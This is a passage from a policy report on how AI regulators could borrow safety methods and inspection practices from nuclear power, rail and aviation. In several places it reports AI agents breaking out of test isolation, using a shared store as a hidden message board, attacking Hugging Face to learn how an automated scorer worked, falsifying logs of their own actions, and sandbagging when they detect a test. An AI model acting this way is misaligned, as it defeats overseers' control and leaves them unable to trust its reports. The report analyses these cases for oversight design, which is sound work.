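Nuclear engineers also try to calculate the chance of an accident. They break the accident into steps, such as a pipe leaking, a pump failing to start and the backup pump failing too. They estimate the chance of each step from records and combine the results. This easily gives a badly wrong answer when safeguards can fail for the same reason.

Suppose the imagined company uses a filter to block an agent's forbidden connections and a monitor to shut the agent down if one gets through. Each fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000.

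Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures share a cause, such as a stolen administrator password that can disable both. The chance of a shared failure is 1/10 × 1/100, or 0.001. Each safeguard also fails separately 9 times in 1,000, so the chance of two separate failures coinciding is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, nearly 11 times the first answer. Giving the two safeguards different administrators might reduce that total far more than halving the filter's separate failures, which would barely change it.

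This way of thinking carries over well. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack describes test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Many of them shared a login for Artifactory, an internal store from which agents could fetch software. Agents used that login to gain administrator access, and they exchanged messages through the store.

Shared causes can also develop slowly. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the same company policies govern the agent's permissions, the review of its code and the level at which its monitor raises an alarm. Under pressure to work faster, staff may relax all three together. A monitor built on a model like the agent's could also share the agent's weaknesses. METR's investigators used AI to analyse the attack. Their chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said the AI was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning, according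 to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The numbers are much harder to get. Reactor analysts can estimate how often a pump will fail to start because operators have started similar pumps many thousands of times. Carlucci and colleagues considered this kind of calculation for loss of control of AI but rejected it because nobody has an established way to break such an event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how models tend to behave are still too immature. The method is more promising for cyberattacks by people who use AI. SaferAI, a nonprofit, has modelled some of these using a standard list of attack techniques and decades of intelligence about attackers.

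The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of sessions that went well and an estimate of the incidents that nobody noticed.

Test results for AI models can resemble failure rates. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, or covert misbehaviour, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that a developer might accept the remaining misbehaviour as residual risk. Before that, a reliability engineer would ask whether the tests resembled real use, and a machine-learning researcher would ask whether the model had detected that it was being tested.

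The calculation changes again when someone is trying to beat the safeguards. Suppose each attempt by an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past both. About 1,200 agents used the main message board during the July attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). If that many agents each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 per cent. The attempts would not stay independent, because the first agent to succeed could tell the others how.

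Nuclear regulators have long treated sabotage separately from equipment failure. They specify the attackers' numbers, weapons and inside knowledge, and require the plant to withstand such an attack. An AI regulator could likewise describe the attackers or agents that a safeguard must stop and have specialists play them. It would need to revise the description as models improved. A reliability analyst would be useful for tracing shared causes of failure, but should probably refuse to give a single figure for the chance of disaster.

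### Rail's three routes to accepting a risk

European railways follow a common safety method when they plan a significant change, such as a new signalling system. They list the hazards and justify accepting each one by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one that has proved safe, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent assessor then checks how they applied the method.

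Codes of practice and comparisons with similar systems save a lot of work. An engineer who installs standard barriers at a level crossing does not have to calculate the risk from scratch, because railways have learned from thousands of other crossings. AI developers have much less experience to draw on, and Carlucci and colleagues found no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI. The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose models, but companies that sign it still have to assess their own models' risks.

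A detailed code would also become outdated quickly. Manheim and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which in less than a year moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then began to process and generate images. They argue that a safety standard written for the original product would have been completely inadequate by the end of 2023, so they want a permanent board to keep audit standards up to date. Such a board could update the standards sooner, but it would still be writing rules for models that few people had used for long.

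In rail, a new system can be judged against an existing one only if the older system has proved acceptably safe in use and the two have similar functions, connections and operating conditions. The natural comparison for a new AI model is the developer's previous one, which may have been on sale for only a few months, too short a time to reveal rare or slow harms. The new model may also behave differently under the same safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues warn that engineers can change the model overnight while the monitors remain tuned to the old one.

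A model's operating conditions can change even when the model does not. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT called a language model repeatedly so that it could pursue multi-step plans. Developers had tested the underlying model as a text generator. Manheim and colleagues say that no internal audit foresaw or tested for this use. Once customers began running the model as an agent, a railway assessor would have reason to reject the earlier tests as a basis for comparison.

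The two routes are still useful for the more ordinary parts of an AI company. Its door locks, staff rotas and password controls resemble those at other companies, and established security standards cover many of them. An inspector could accept those standards and use the time saved to examine the model.

The most serious hazards can only be assessed by explicit estimation, which is difficult because data is scarce. The railway method helps by allowing estimates in words as well as numbers. But where a failure of technical equipment could directly cause a catastrophic accident, the usual target is no more than one failure in a billion operating hours, and nobody could demonstrate a rate close to that for a language model.

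Railway companies also have a test for deciding whether a change needs the full procedure, and this test would transfer more easily. They consider how bad a failure could be, how new and complex the change is, and whether they could monitor and reverse it. An AI regulator could ask the same questions about a model update. A developer that published a model for anyone to download could not reverse the release, because it could never recall the copies.

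### Incident reporting and accident investigation

American aviation has separate systems for learning from small mistakes and from accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff. NASA removes names from the reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives penalties for an unintentional breach that the person reported within ten days. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. It can demand evidence but cannot fine anyone or change the rules. Airlines and manufacturers help it establish the facts, but the board writes its own analysis, and people who sue for damages cannot use its report as evidence.

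These systems do not guarantee that anyone will act in time. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. A National Academies review found that the aviation regulator and the Army had not done enough beforehand to identify and address recurring collision risks, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026). The Army's inquiry found "breakdowns across all layers of conflict management", as AviationPros' *Army Findings Inject Urgency Into Air Safety Bill Talks* reports. Congressional leaders took until November 2026 to agree in principle on a central NTSB recommendation, that aircraft receive the positions of nearby traffic as well as broadcast their own. They had still not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*.

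Some countries also fail to publish what their investigators learn. *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes complaints that national agencies have released too few accident reports to help improve safety. AI regulators should copy aviation's best practice, since its normal practice sometimes falls short.

AI incident reporting is at an earlier stage. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice form had instead submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer (2026) describes the response in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a defence official to design a process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary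 practices for handling incidents. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Britain has no effective AI incident reporting system, and nobody has to tell Parliament when a company refuses to give the AI Security Institute early access to a model.

The American plans concern reports from companies to the government, while aviation's confidential scheme takes reports from individuals, including reports their employers might prefer to keep quiet. After OpenAI's dismissals in October, AI staff might well value similar protection. They would also need to know what to report. Pilots know what a near miss looks like, but an engineer who saw the first message from one OpenAI agent to others, on 12 May, could easily have thought it harmless, because it was only a request for a missing file.

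According to OpenAI's own inquiry, a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They took it offline, blocked the known weaknesses and removed the shared login from new work, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting out through a different weakness. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended.

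Staff repaired the visible fault and restarted the work, while the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the agents were communicating on a message board. Accident investigators would recognise this pattern. It also resembles the late shutdown order that Carlucci and colleagues had identified in June, although a warning about acting too late would fit many accidents.

METR and Redwood Research concentrated on the agents. Their three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They concluded that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. They also ran experiments, using about $400,000 of free computing credits. Air-crash investigators lack this advantage because they cannot fly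 a wrecked aircraft again to see whether the fault recurs.

However, the evidence was less reliable than flight recorder data. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. An experienced investigator would know to look for a second, independent record, but spotting the falsified passages took someone who understood how agents use software tools. There was also so much material that the team had to rely heavily on AI tools, which Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, described as "a little bit sloppy".

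OpenAI decided what the outside investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. It did not let them investigate a later break-in by the agents to OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express quotes Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as saying that the break-in was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was. But OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. METR said the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

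METR also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced decisions about editing and redaction, though it stood by its findings. NTSB investigators have less reason to worry about this because they do not need an invitation. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer, rejects the argument that AI is too secret for such access, since inspectors already see inside nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also guard their intellectual property.

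Two recent proposals aim to make these inquiries more regular. METR wants companies to log incidents and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved and analyse their training data. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat introduced a bill on 18 November to create a national board for cyber and AI investigations (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The board would look for root causes and recommend changes, but could not enforce them or assign legal liability (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*).

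The new board would follow the aviation model closely, except that it would sit inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s to make it independent. A board without enforcement powers also needs a regulator that can act on its advice, as Britain's early railway inspectors discovered. The new board would be of little use if companies could refuse to give it their logs.

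Few recruits will know all these methods, so an agency has to look for different people depending on which ones it needs.

| Method | What carries over | What does not | Recruit who brings it |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | The search for missing, mistaken or late instructions | A way to tell whether a model is deceptive | System-safety engineer |
| Safety cases | An explicit argument from evidence to claim, starting during design | The expectation that a case will stay valid for years | Safety-case assessor from nuclear power, rail or defence |
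| Probabilistic risk assessment | The search for shared causes of failure | Failure rates from long records, and the assumption that failures are random | Reliability analyst, working with a security specialist |
| Rail's risk-acceptance routes | The test for significant changes, and existing codes for ordinary security | Codes and comparisons for the model itself | Railway safety assessor |
| Confidential reporting | Protection for staff, and a recipient separate from the regulator | A settled idea of what counts as a near miss | Manager or analyst from an aviation reporting scheme |
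| Accident investigation | Independent control of evidence, and the search for causes beyond the last mistake | Reliance on records that the machine cannot alter | Accident investigator, working with a machine-learning researcher |

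## Whether subject knowledge or inspection skill finds more faults

An agency with one post to fill may have to choose between a candidate who understands AI models and one who knows how to inspect a company. Before a company corrects a fault, an inspector usually has to recognise it, prove that it exists and press managers until they act. Subject knowledge helps most with recognising faults, while inspection skill helps most with proving them and getting managers to act. Economists and management researchers have analysed thousands of inspections of reactors, factories and oil platforms to find out why some inspectors report more faults than others. Their results suggest that practical training and larger teams help, but they did not directly compare subject specialists with professional inspectors.

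### A two-step model

Suppose a company has 100 equally serious faults. A machine-learning specialist recognises 80 of them but can prove and pursue only 30 per cent of those. A professional inspector recognises only 40 but gets 70 per cent of those corrected. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all faults that each gets corrected, which is 24 per cent for the specialist and 28 per cent for the inspector.

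| Who inspects | Faults recognised | Share of those proved and pursued | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Inspector alone | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Both, each doing what they do best | 80% | 70% | 56% |

The specialist notices twice as many faults as the inspector but gets fewer corrected. This ranking is fragile, because the two would tie if the specialist could pursue 35 per cent of the faults instead of 30.

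The pair does far better than either person alone, provided they understand each other. Suppose the specialist reports that the model deliberately underperformed in a hacking test, but the inspector doesn't know which records would prove it or what to ask the engineers. If the inspector can't follow up half of the specialist's findings for this reason, the pair corrects 28 per cent of the faults, no more than the inspector would correct alone.

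A mixed pair costs two salaries, so it should be compared with two people from the same background. If two inspectors visited the same company and their successes were independent, they would get about 48 per cent of the faults corrected (1 − 0.72²). Two specialists would get about 42 per cent corrected (1 − 0.76²). Both figures are probably too high, since people with the same training tend to miss the same things.

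The agency could instead send the two inspectors to different companies, where each would correct 28 faults, for the same total of 56 that the mixed pair corrects at one company. An agency with thousands of similar sites might therefore gain nothing by pairing inspectors. But there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so an AI agency would soon run out of other places to send the second inspector.

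In this model, the specialist would gain more from enforcement training and the inspector from technical training. Raising the specialist's chance of pursuing a fault from 30 to 40 per cent would increase the number of corrected faults from 24 to 32, while raising recognition by ten percentage points would add only three. For the inspector, ten more points of recognition would add seven corrected faults, and ten more points of enforcement skill would add only four.

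All this assumes that faults are equally serious and that hard-to-recognise faults are no harder to prove. Neither assumption is likely to hold at an AI company. Managers can hardly deny that an approval form is missing, but they could argue for weeks over whether a model deliberately underperformed in a test. If the subtle faults are also the most dangerous, a specialist who corrects 24 faults, including the worst one, does more good than an inspector who corrects 28 minor ones.

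### What inspection records leave out

Inspection records can't show what percentage of faults real inspectors find, because they list only the faults that someone found and chose to report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites a factory in Pakistan that passed an audit of its working conditions in 2012. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. An auditor needs no technical knowledge to recognise a locked exit, but a factory can unlock one for the day of a visit.

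*The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein, 1989) estimates how often plants broke the rules, using data from more than 1,000 inspections of commercial reactors by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American regulator. Its statistical models allow for the possibility that inspectors missed some violations and that violations persisted from one inspection to the next. If an inspector regularly reports fewer violations than colleagues do at similar plants, a model of this kind can attribute part of the gap to missed violations. Feinstein used the models to study how detection rates differed between inspectors and how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences at the plants.

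This comes close to measuring the chance that an inspector will find and report a fault, but the researcher has to infer the missed violations from the reported ones. Detection rates also don't show why inspectors differ. An inspector with a low rate might know too little about reactors or too readily accept what plant managers say.

Some inspectors also leave out faults on purpose. Short and colleagues cite earlier research on government inspectors finding that newcomers tend to report every breach because they lack the confidence to judge which ones are dangerous. Experienced inspectors may let a trivial breach pass. A fall in reported violations could therefore mean that an inspector has become careless, that the inspector's judgement has improved, or that the plant has become safer. Most of the available studies count reported violations or sanctions, so this ambiguity affects many of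 their findings.

### Technical training and recent practice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) trains its own investigators, which makes it a good place to study the effect of technical knowledge. Macher, Mayo and Nickerson (2011), in *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap*, found that investigators who inspect drug plants differ considerably, partly because of their training and experience. An earlier draft, *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, covers 14,162 inspections by 783 investigators at 3,753 plants between 1990 and 2003, though its figures may have changed before publication.

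Macher and colleagues estimated the chance that an inspection would end with the FDA recommending sanctions. After accounting for the types of drug a plant made, its complexity, the reason for the visit and the result of the previous inspection, they found that the outcome still depended a great deal on the investigator. Investigators who differed clearly from the average raised the chance of such a recommendation by an average of 17 percentage points, and one raised it by 44.

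Technical courses had mixed effects. Investigators who had taken a course on industrial sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to make a sanctions finding, while those who had taken one on the manufacture of active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. A course on pre-approval drug inspections also lowered the chance by about 22 points, though the evidence was weaker.

Technical knowledge seems to do more than reveal faults, since at least one of the courses lowered the number of sanctions findings. An investigator who understands how a plant makes an ingredient may also recognise that an odd reading is harmless. Similarly, a specialist auditing an AI company might clear a result that alarmed a generalist. Another possible explanation is that investigators who took the courses then inspected different kinds of plant, although the main results held when the researchers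 allowed for differences between the most frequently inspected plants. The draft is good evidence that technical training changes inspectors' conclusions, but it cannot show whether those conclusions became more accurate, because the researchers did not know which plants deserved sanctions.

Recent practice had a clearer effect. Investigators who had done ten inspections in the previous 12 months were 20 percentage points more likely to make a sanctions finding than those who had done five, and those who had done 15 were 24 points more likely. Inspections from the year before that generally made no detectable difference. Macher and colleagues suggest that this is because investigators forget. An AI inspectorate might oversee too few companies to give each inspector ten visits a year, so it might have to run practice inspections or lend inspectors to other regulators to maintain their skills.

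Short and colleagues provide better evidence on different kinds of training. They studied 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The factories mostly made goods such as clothing, electronics and toys. Auditors used a common checklist for hazards and abuses such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

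The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so that auditors would not seem more skilled just because they had inspected a dangerous one. The auditing company chose teams mainly by language, availability and the need for one qualified lead auditor, so it had little opportunity to send its best people to the worst factories.

Each additional course in auditing skills was associated with 0.14 more violations per audit, so a team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses would report about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Short and colleagues found no detectable effect from training in the standards of a particular certificate or in the client's own programme. Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not report significantly more violations either.

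The study does not show whether inspection skill matters more than subject knowledge, because it counted courses on national labour laws together with courses on detecting a falsified payroll. The result for graduate degrees is also weak evidence against hiring people with doctorates in machine learning. Only 13 per cent of the teams included anyone with a master's degree, and noticing that a factory has no first-aid supplies does not require postgraduate study.

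Experience made a larger difference. Teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company, though the increase eventually levelled off. A rough calculation from the study's rounded figures suggests that a team whose longest-serving member had five years' service reported about a fifth more violations than one where that member had one year. Managers told the researchers that auditors pick up tricks over time, such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there during the audit.

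That trick depends on knowing both factories and how people hide things, so the two abilities may be harder to separate in practice than in the model. An AI inspector would need similar knowledge, such as how a team could repeat a failed safety test until the AI system passed and then file only the last result. People who have run such tests would probably think of this sooner than a factory auditor, but they may never have had reason to suspect a colleague of doing it.

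### Returning inspectors

An inspector who has visited a company before should find their way around faster. At an AI company that could save days, because each developer has its own software, test environments and terminology. The studies suggest that familiarity also has a drawback.

In the factory audits, teams that included someone from a previous visit reported 4 per cent fewer violations (about 6.2 instead of 6.5), after allowing for factories' general improvement from one audit to the next. The researchers suggest that returning auditors concentrate on the problems they noticed before, and may come to see things from the managers' point of view.

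In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) looked at whether medical device makers later had to recall products, a measure that doesn't depend on what the inspector wrote. According to Today's Medical Developments, Ball chose this measure because a drop in violations could mean a plant has improved, while recalls are "hard to manipulate". The study covered 4,767 FDA inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years (DOTmed, 2017).

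Inspection results generally predicted recalls well, but became unreliable as an investigator gained experience of a particular plant. The risk of a recall was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57 per cent higher after the third. If 10 in 100 plants had a recall within a given period after a first visit, about 12 would after a second and 16 after a third.

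The estimate for third visits rests on only 171 cases, compared with 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, according to an appendix by Ball and colleagues. Some of the extra recalls may also have occurred because the agency sent investigators back to plants that were already in trouble. In 73 per cent of repeat visits, the same investigator had done the plant's previous inspection. The increase held regardless of the inspection's outcome, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. DOTmed reports an estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 per cent, but that figure assumes that familiarity caused the extra recalls.

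Evidence from offshore oil supports the same conclusion. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (2013) found that inspectors more familiar with a platform's operator imposed milder sanctions. The researchers did not mention this result in their later summaries of the project, so it deserves less weight. The researchers also cite a 2011 study by Jin and Lee that found evidence of collusion between inspectors and restaurants, and a 1992 study of nursing homes in which inspectors who identified with the industry gave better ratings.

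These findings do not necessarily mean that AI agencies should replace the whole team every time. The factory auditors found only slightly fewer faults when they returned, and they had a checklist that a newcomer could use at once. An evaluator who has spent weeks learning how a developer's agents connect to its servers has knowledge that would take a newcomer much longer to acquire. An agency could keep one such person and change the rest of the team, though the factory study suggests that even one returning member may reduce the number of faults found.

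### Extra inspectors

The effect of team size is hard to measure because agencies may send more inspectors where they expect more trouble. *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen, 2016) avoids this problem by using changes in the weather in the Gulf of Mexico, where inspectors fly to oil and gas platforms by helicopter. When high winds prevented flights to part of a district, the regulator sent the inspectors who would have gone there along on flights to platforms that were still within reach. Some platforms therefore got an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to their safety.

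Muehlenbachs and colleagues studied 2,008 annual inspections in one large district between October 2003 and September 2010. They predicted team size from differences in 8 a.m. wind speed between five weather buoys. An inspector could issue a warning, shut down a piece of equipment or close the whole platform. Closing a large platform could cost its operator more than $900,000 a day.

A simple comparison of the records gives the following picture:

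| Inspectors | Inspections | Equipment shut down | Whole platform closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,396 | 19.6% | 1.5% |
| Two | 509 | 25.0% | 4.3% |
| Three | 89 | 33.7% | 10.1% |

These raw figures probably exaggerate the benefit, since the platforms that received larger teams also had more accidents afterwards. But when the researchers used only the differences in team size caused by the weather, an extra inspector still increased the number and severity of sanctions. By their measure, the extra inspector added more severity than a typical inspection produced in total, so the regulator could have imposed tougher sanctions overall by sending larger teams on fewer inspections. The offshore result is more favourable to teams than the two-step model, in which a pair at one company only equalled two inspectors at separate companies.

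The benefit could have come at either step of the model. On a platform, one inspector can read the paperwork while another tests the safety devices, which helps them to recognise faults. A colleague's presence may also make it easier to issue a penalty, because an operator would have to persuade two people instead of one. Government investigators reported that platform staff tried to discourage inspectors with remarks such as "there goes my bonus".

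It is unclear whether tougher sanctions made the platforms safer. Spills, explosions and injuries fell substantially in the year after a visit from a larger team, but the fall was not statistically significant. Only 8.3 per cent of inspections were followed by a serious incident within a year, so even a real improvement would have been hard to detect. AI regulators would have the same problem if they judged their inspectors by the number of disasters.

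Adding another inspector with similar training is also different from adding someone from another profession. The factory study comes a little closer to testing a mixture, because it compared all-male, all-female and mixed teams. All-female teams reported 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams reported 7 per cent more. The difference between mixed and all-female teams was too small to be meaningful. Auditors told the researchers that most workers were women, who spoke more openly to female auditors, and that some male managers found it harder to open up to women.

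Who asks the questions can therefore affect what an audit uncovers. At an AI company, engineers might speak more freely to an auditor who understands their work, while an experienced investigator might learn more from an executive. This is a plausible reason to mix professions, but the factory study is not direct evidence for it.

### Planting faults for teams to find

None of these studies concerns frontier AI, where inspectors have far fewer settled standards to work from. Research on AI auditing adds little evidence, because Stein and colleagues did not directly measure how well audits work and published evaluations rarely give the evaluators' background.

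An experiment could provide the missing evidence. The organisers would create a mock AI company with a working model, internal records and people playing its staff, then plant faults that only the organisers knew about. Finding some of these faults should depend heavily on technical knowledge, and finding others on investigative skill.

| Planted fault | How a team could recognise it | How a team could prove it |
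|---|---|---|
| The model underperforms when it detects a hacking test | Notice that its scores change when the test looks like ordinary work | Repeat the result and rule out other causes |
| The release committee saw scores from an older version of the model | Compare version numbers in the test report and the release record | Show which version the company released and what the committee received |
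| A manager ignored a failed safeguard test | Notice a gap between the test and the release decision | Interview staff separately and compare their accounts |
| An engineer altered a log after an incident | Find a mismatch with a second record | Secure both records and establish who had access |

The organisers should also plant harmless oddities, such as an unusual score with an innocent explanation. A team that reported everything would then gain marks for real faults but lose marks for false alarms. This would avoid the main weakness of studies in which more violations count as better inspection.

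Each team would have two people, and all teams would get the same number of days and the same access. Some teams would have two machine-learning specialists, some two professional inspectors and some one of each. The organisers would pair people at random, so that friends or especially capable colleagues could not choose to work together. They could also give half of the mixed pairs a week of joint training, to find out how much misunderstanding between the professions reduces the number of faults found.

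The teams' notes would show which faults they had recognised. A panel that didn't know the teams' backgrounds would then read each report and decide whether the evidence proved the fault. The organisers would tell the people playing managers to deny problems at first and to correct them only when a team presented adequate proof. The organisers could then estimate the chance of success at each step and replace the invented percentages in the model with measured ones.

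Suppose the experiment used 20 planted faults and the scores of similar teams typically varied by about three faults (the standard deviation). The organisers would need about nine teams of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of four faults between the two kinds, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That would take 27 machine-learning specialists, slightly more than METR's entire listed technical staff.

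Smaller differences would be much harder to detect. In the two-step model, a mixed pair corrects 56 per cent of faults and two inspectors correct about 48 per cent. Detecting that difference, 1.6 faults out of 20, would take about 55 teams of each kind. The organisers could recruit fewer people by having each person inspect several mock companies with different partners. Each company would need its own set of faults so that nobody could reuse earlier answers.

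A cheaper version could use records from a real incident that the company has not made public. Teams would see only what the company's staff knew at the time and decide whether the work should continue. The July attack on Hugging Face would not work because too many candidates have read about it.

Even a good mock company would contain only faults its designers had thought of, and the teams would know there was something to find. The mock company also could not cut off an evaluator's access or hire a more lenient firm the following year, so a team that did well there might still hold back when its income depended on the company it was inspecting. A regulator could later make the test more realistic by planting a few harmless faults in real audits, with the agreement of a senior manager at the company.

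## Pay, independence and hiring from the companies under inspection

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that need inspecting, or have left with shares in them. A regulator that refuses to hire them may not understand what it inspects, but those it hires may be lenient because they have former colleagues at the company, own shares in it or hope to return to a better-paid job there. Private auditors have the same difficulty. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding every expert with shares in a frontier company could leave too few qualified auditors.

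### Pay and hiring at the European AI Office

In March 2024 Gerard de Graaf, the EU's digital envoy to the United States, was trying to recruit Stanford and Berkeley graduates for the new AI Office. He said in Marketplace's *First stop on the road to regulating AI?* that a junior technologist with a master's degree would start on $65,000 to $80,000, while an AI company might offer a couple of hundred thousand dollars. He appealed instead to their wish to do good.

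Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that by autumn 2025 the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. Technical workers at the top AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Someone on $1 million a year would take a pay cut of at least 88 per cent before tax, though EU staff pay very little tax, which narrows the gap. Even METR, a nonprofit, offers its researchers at least twice the EU maximum.

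Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office can employ only EU citizens and was under pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI talent with European nationality was very small, and that many of them had moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

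Senior posts were particularly slow to fill. Petropoulos and Reddel complained in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser more than 100 days after it was set up. Both posts were still empty in autumn 2025, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute pays more than the EU's AI Office and started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. In 2025, at least two people left the AI Office for the institute, which has no AI law to enforce and cannot impose fines. The AI Office has needed such people even more since August 2026, when it gained the power to impose fines.

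The British institute head-hunted staff from AI companies, and within three months of its foundation its recruits had more than 50 years' combined experience at frontier laboratories, according to Petropoulos and Reddel. They report that both the British and American institutes made such hires a key performance indicator. This is a sensible target for expertise, but it doesn't measure independence, so an agency could meet it with people who still own shares in their former employers.

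### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

A regulator with too few specialists can let engineers at the company it inspects do part of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this at Boeing, where some employees are authorized to approve design changes on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft better than most officials could, but Boeing pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

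The 737 MAX showed how this can go wrong. Boeing gave the aircraft a flight-control function called MCAS, which it defended by comparing the airliner with a military tanker. Boeing designed the software for high-speed turns, then changed it to work at low speeds as well, which made it much more aggressive. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

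The FAA then asked a panel of its own staff and outside experts to review how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) lists 28 members from the FAA, NASA and nine non-US aviation authorities, led by a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board. None of the panel members from the FAA had worked on certifying the MAX.

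Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel reviewing the Boeing 737 Max's certification found "an inadequate number of FAA specialists" on the new design, and that those specialists had "inadequate awareness" of the MCAS flight-control system. The panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on some Boeing employees who held FAA authority. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel wanted the FAA to review whether the office that oversaw Boeing had enough engineers.

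AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is adequately engaged. Democratic staff in Congress were harsher a year later. They had collected some 600,000 pages of records, and their report, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed "grossly insufficient oversight". It attributed this to regulatory capture, meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee.

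AI regulators will also have to delegate, because developers have the models, the computers and most of the people who can run the tests. The panel's findings suggest that a regulator can accept this only if it employs enough specialists to notice when a familiar system has changed and to take back important decisions. If the imagined company reported that it had merely adjusted an existing safeguard, someone at the agency would have to know enough to ask what the safeguard now did. The reviewers could not show that a few more FAA engineers would have prevented the crashes. But an agency that saves money on specialists will depend on the company's engineers at the points where their employer has most reason to pressure them.

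### Officials with an eye on their next job

An agency that attracts specialists may lose them to the companies they inspect. Economists have two theories about how the prospect of such a job affects officials' work. Under the "rent-seeking" theory, officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Under the "human capital" theory, they work harder, because a record of tough and skilful enforcement gets them hired.

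deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested both theories on trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent later joined private law firms. The researchers judged toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether its lawyers also referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether they charged the chief executive personally.

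The lawyers who went to firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Those who joined a firm in the top quarter for SEC work had won damages about 28 per cent higher than those who joined a firm with a middling amount, and were about 7 per cent more likely to have brought in criminal prosecutors or charged the chief executive. This fits the human capital theory, although some of these lawyers may have been more able. Lawyers based in Washington, close to the SEC's leaders, and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff showed some signs of leniency, perhaps because contacts count for more in such jobs than a record in court.

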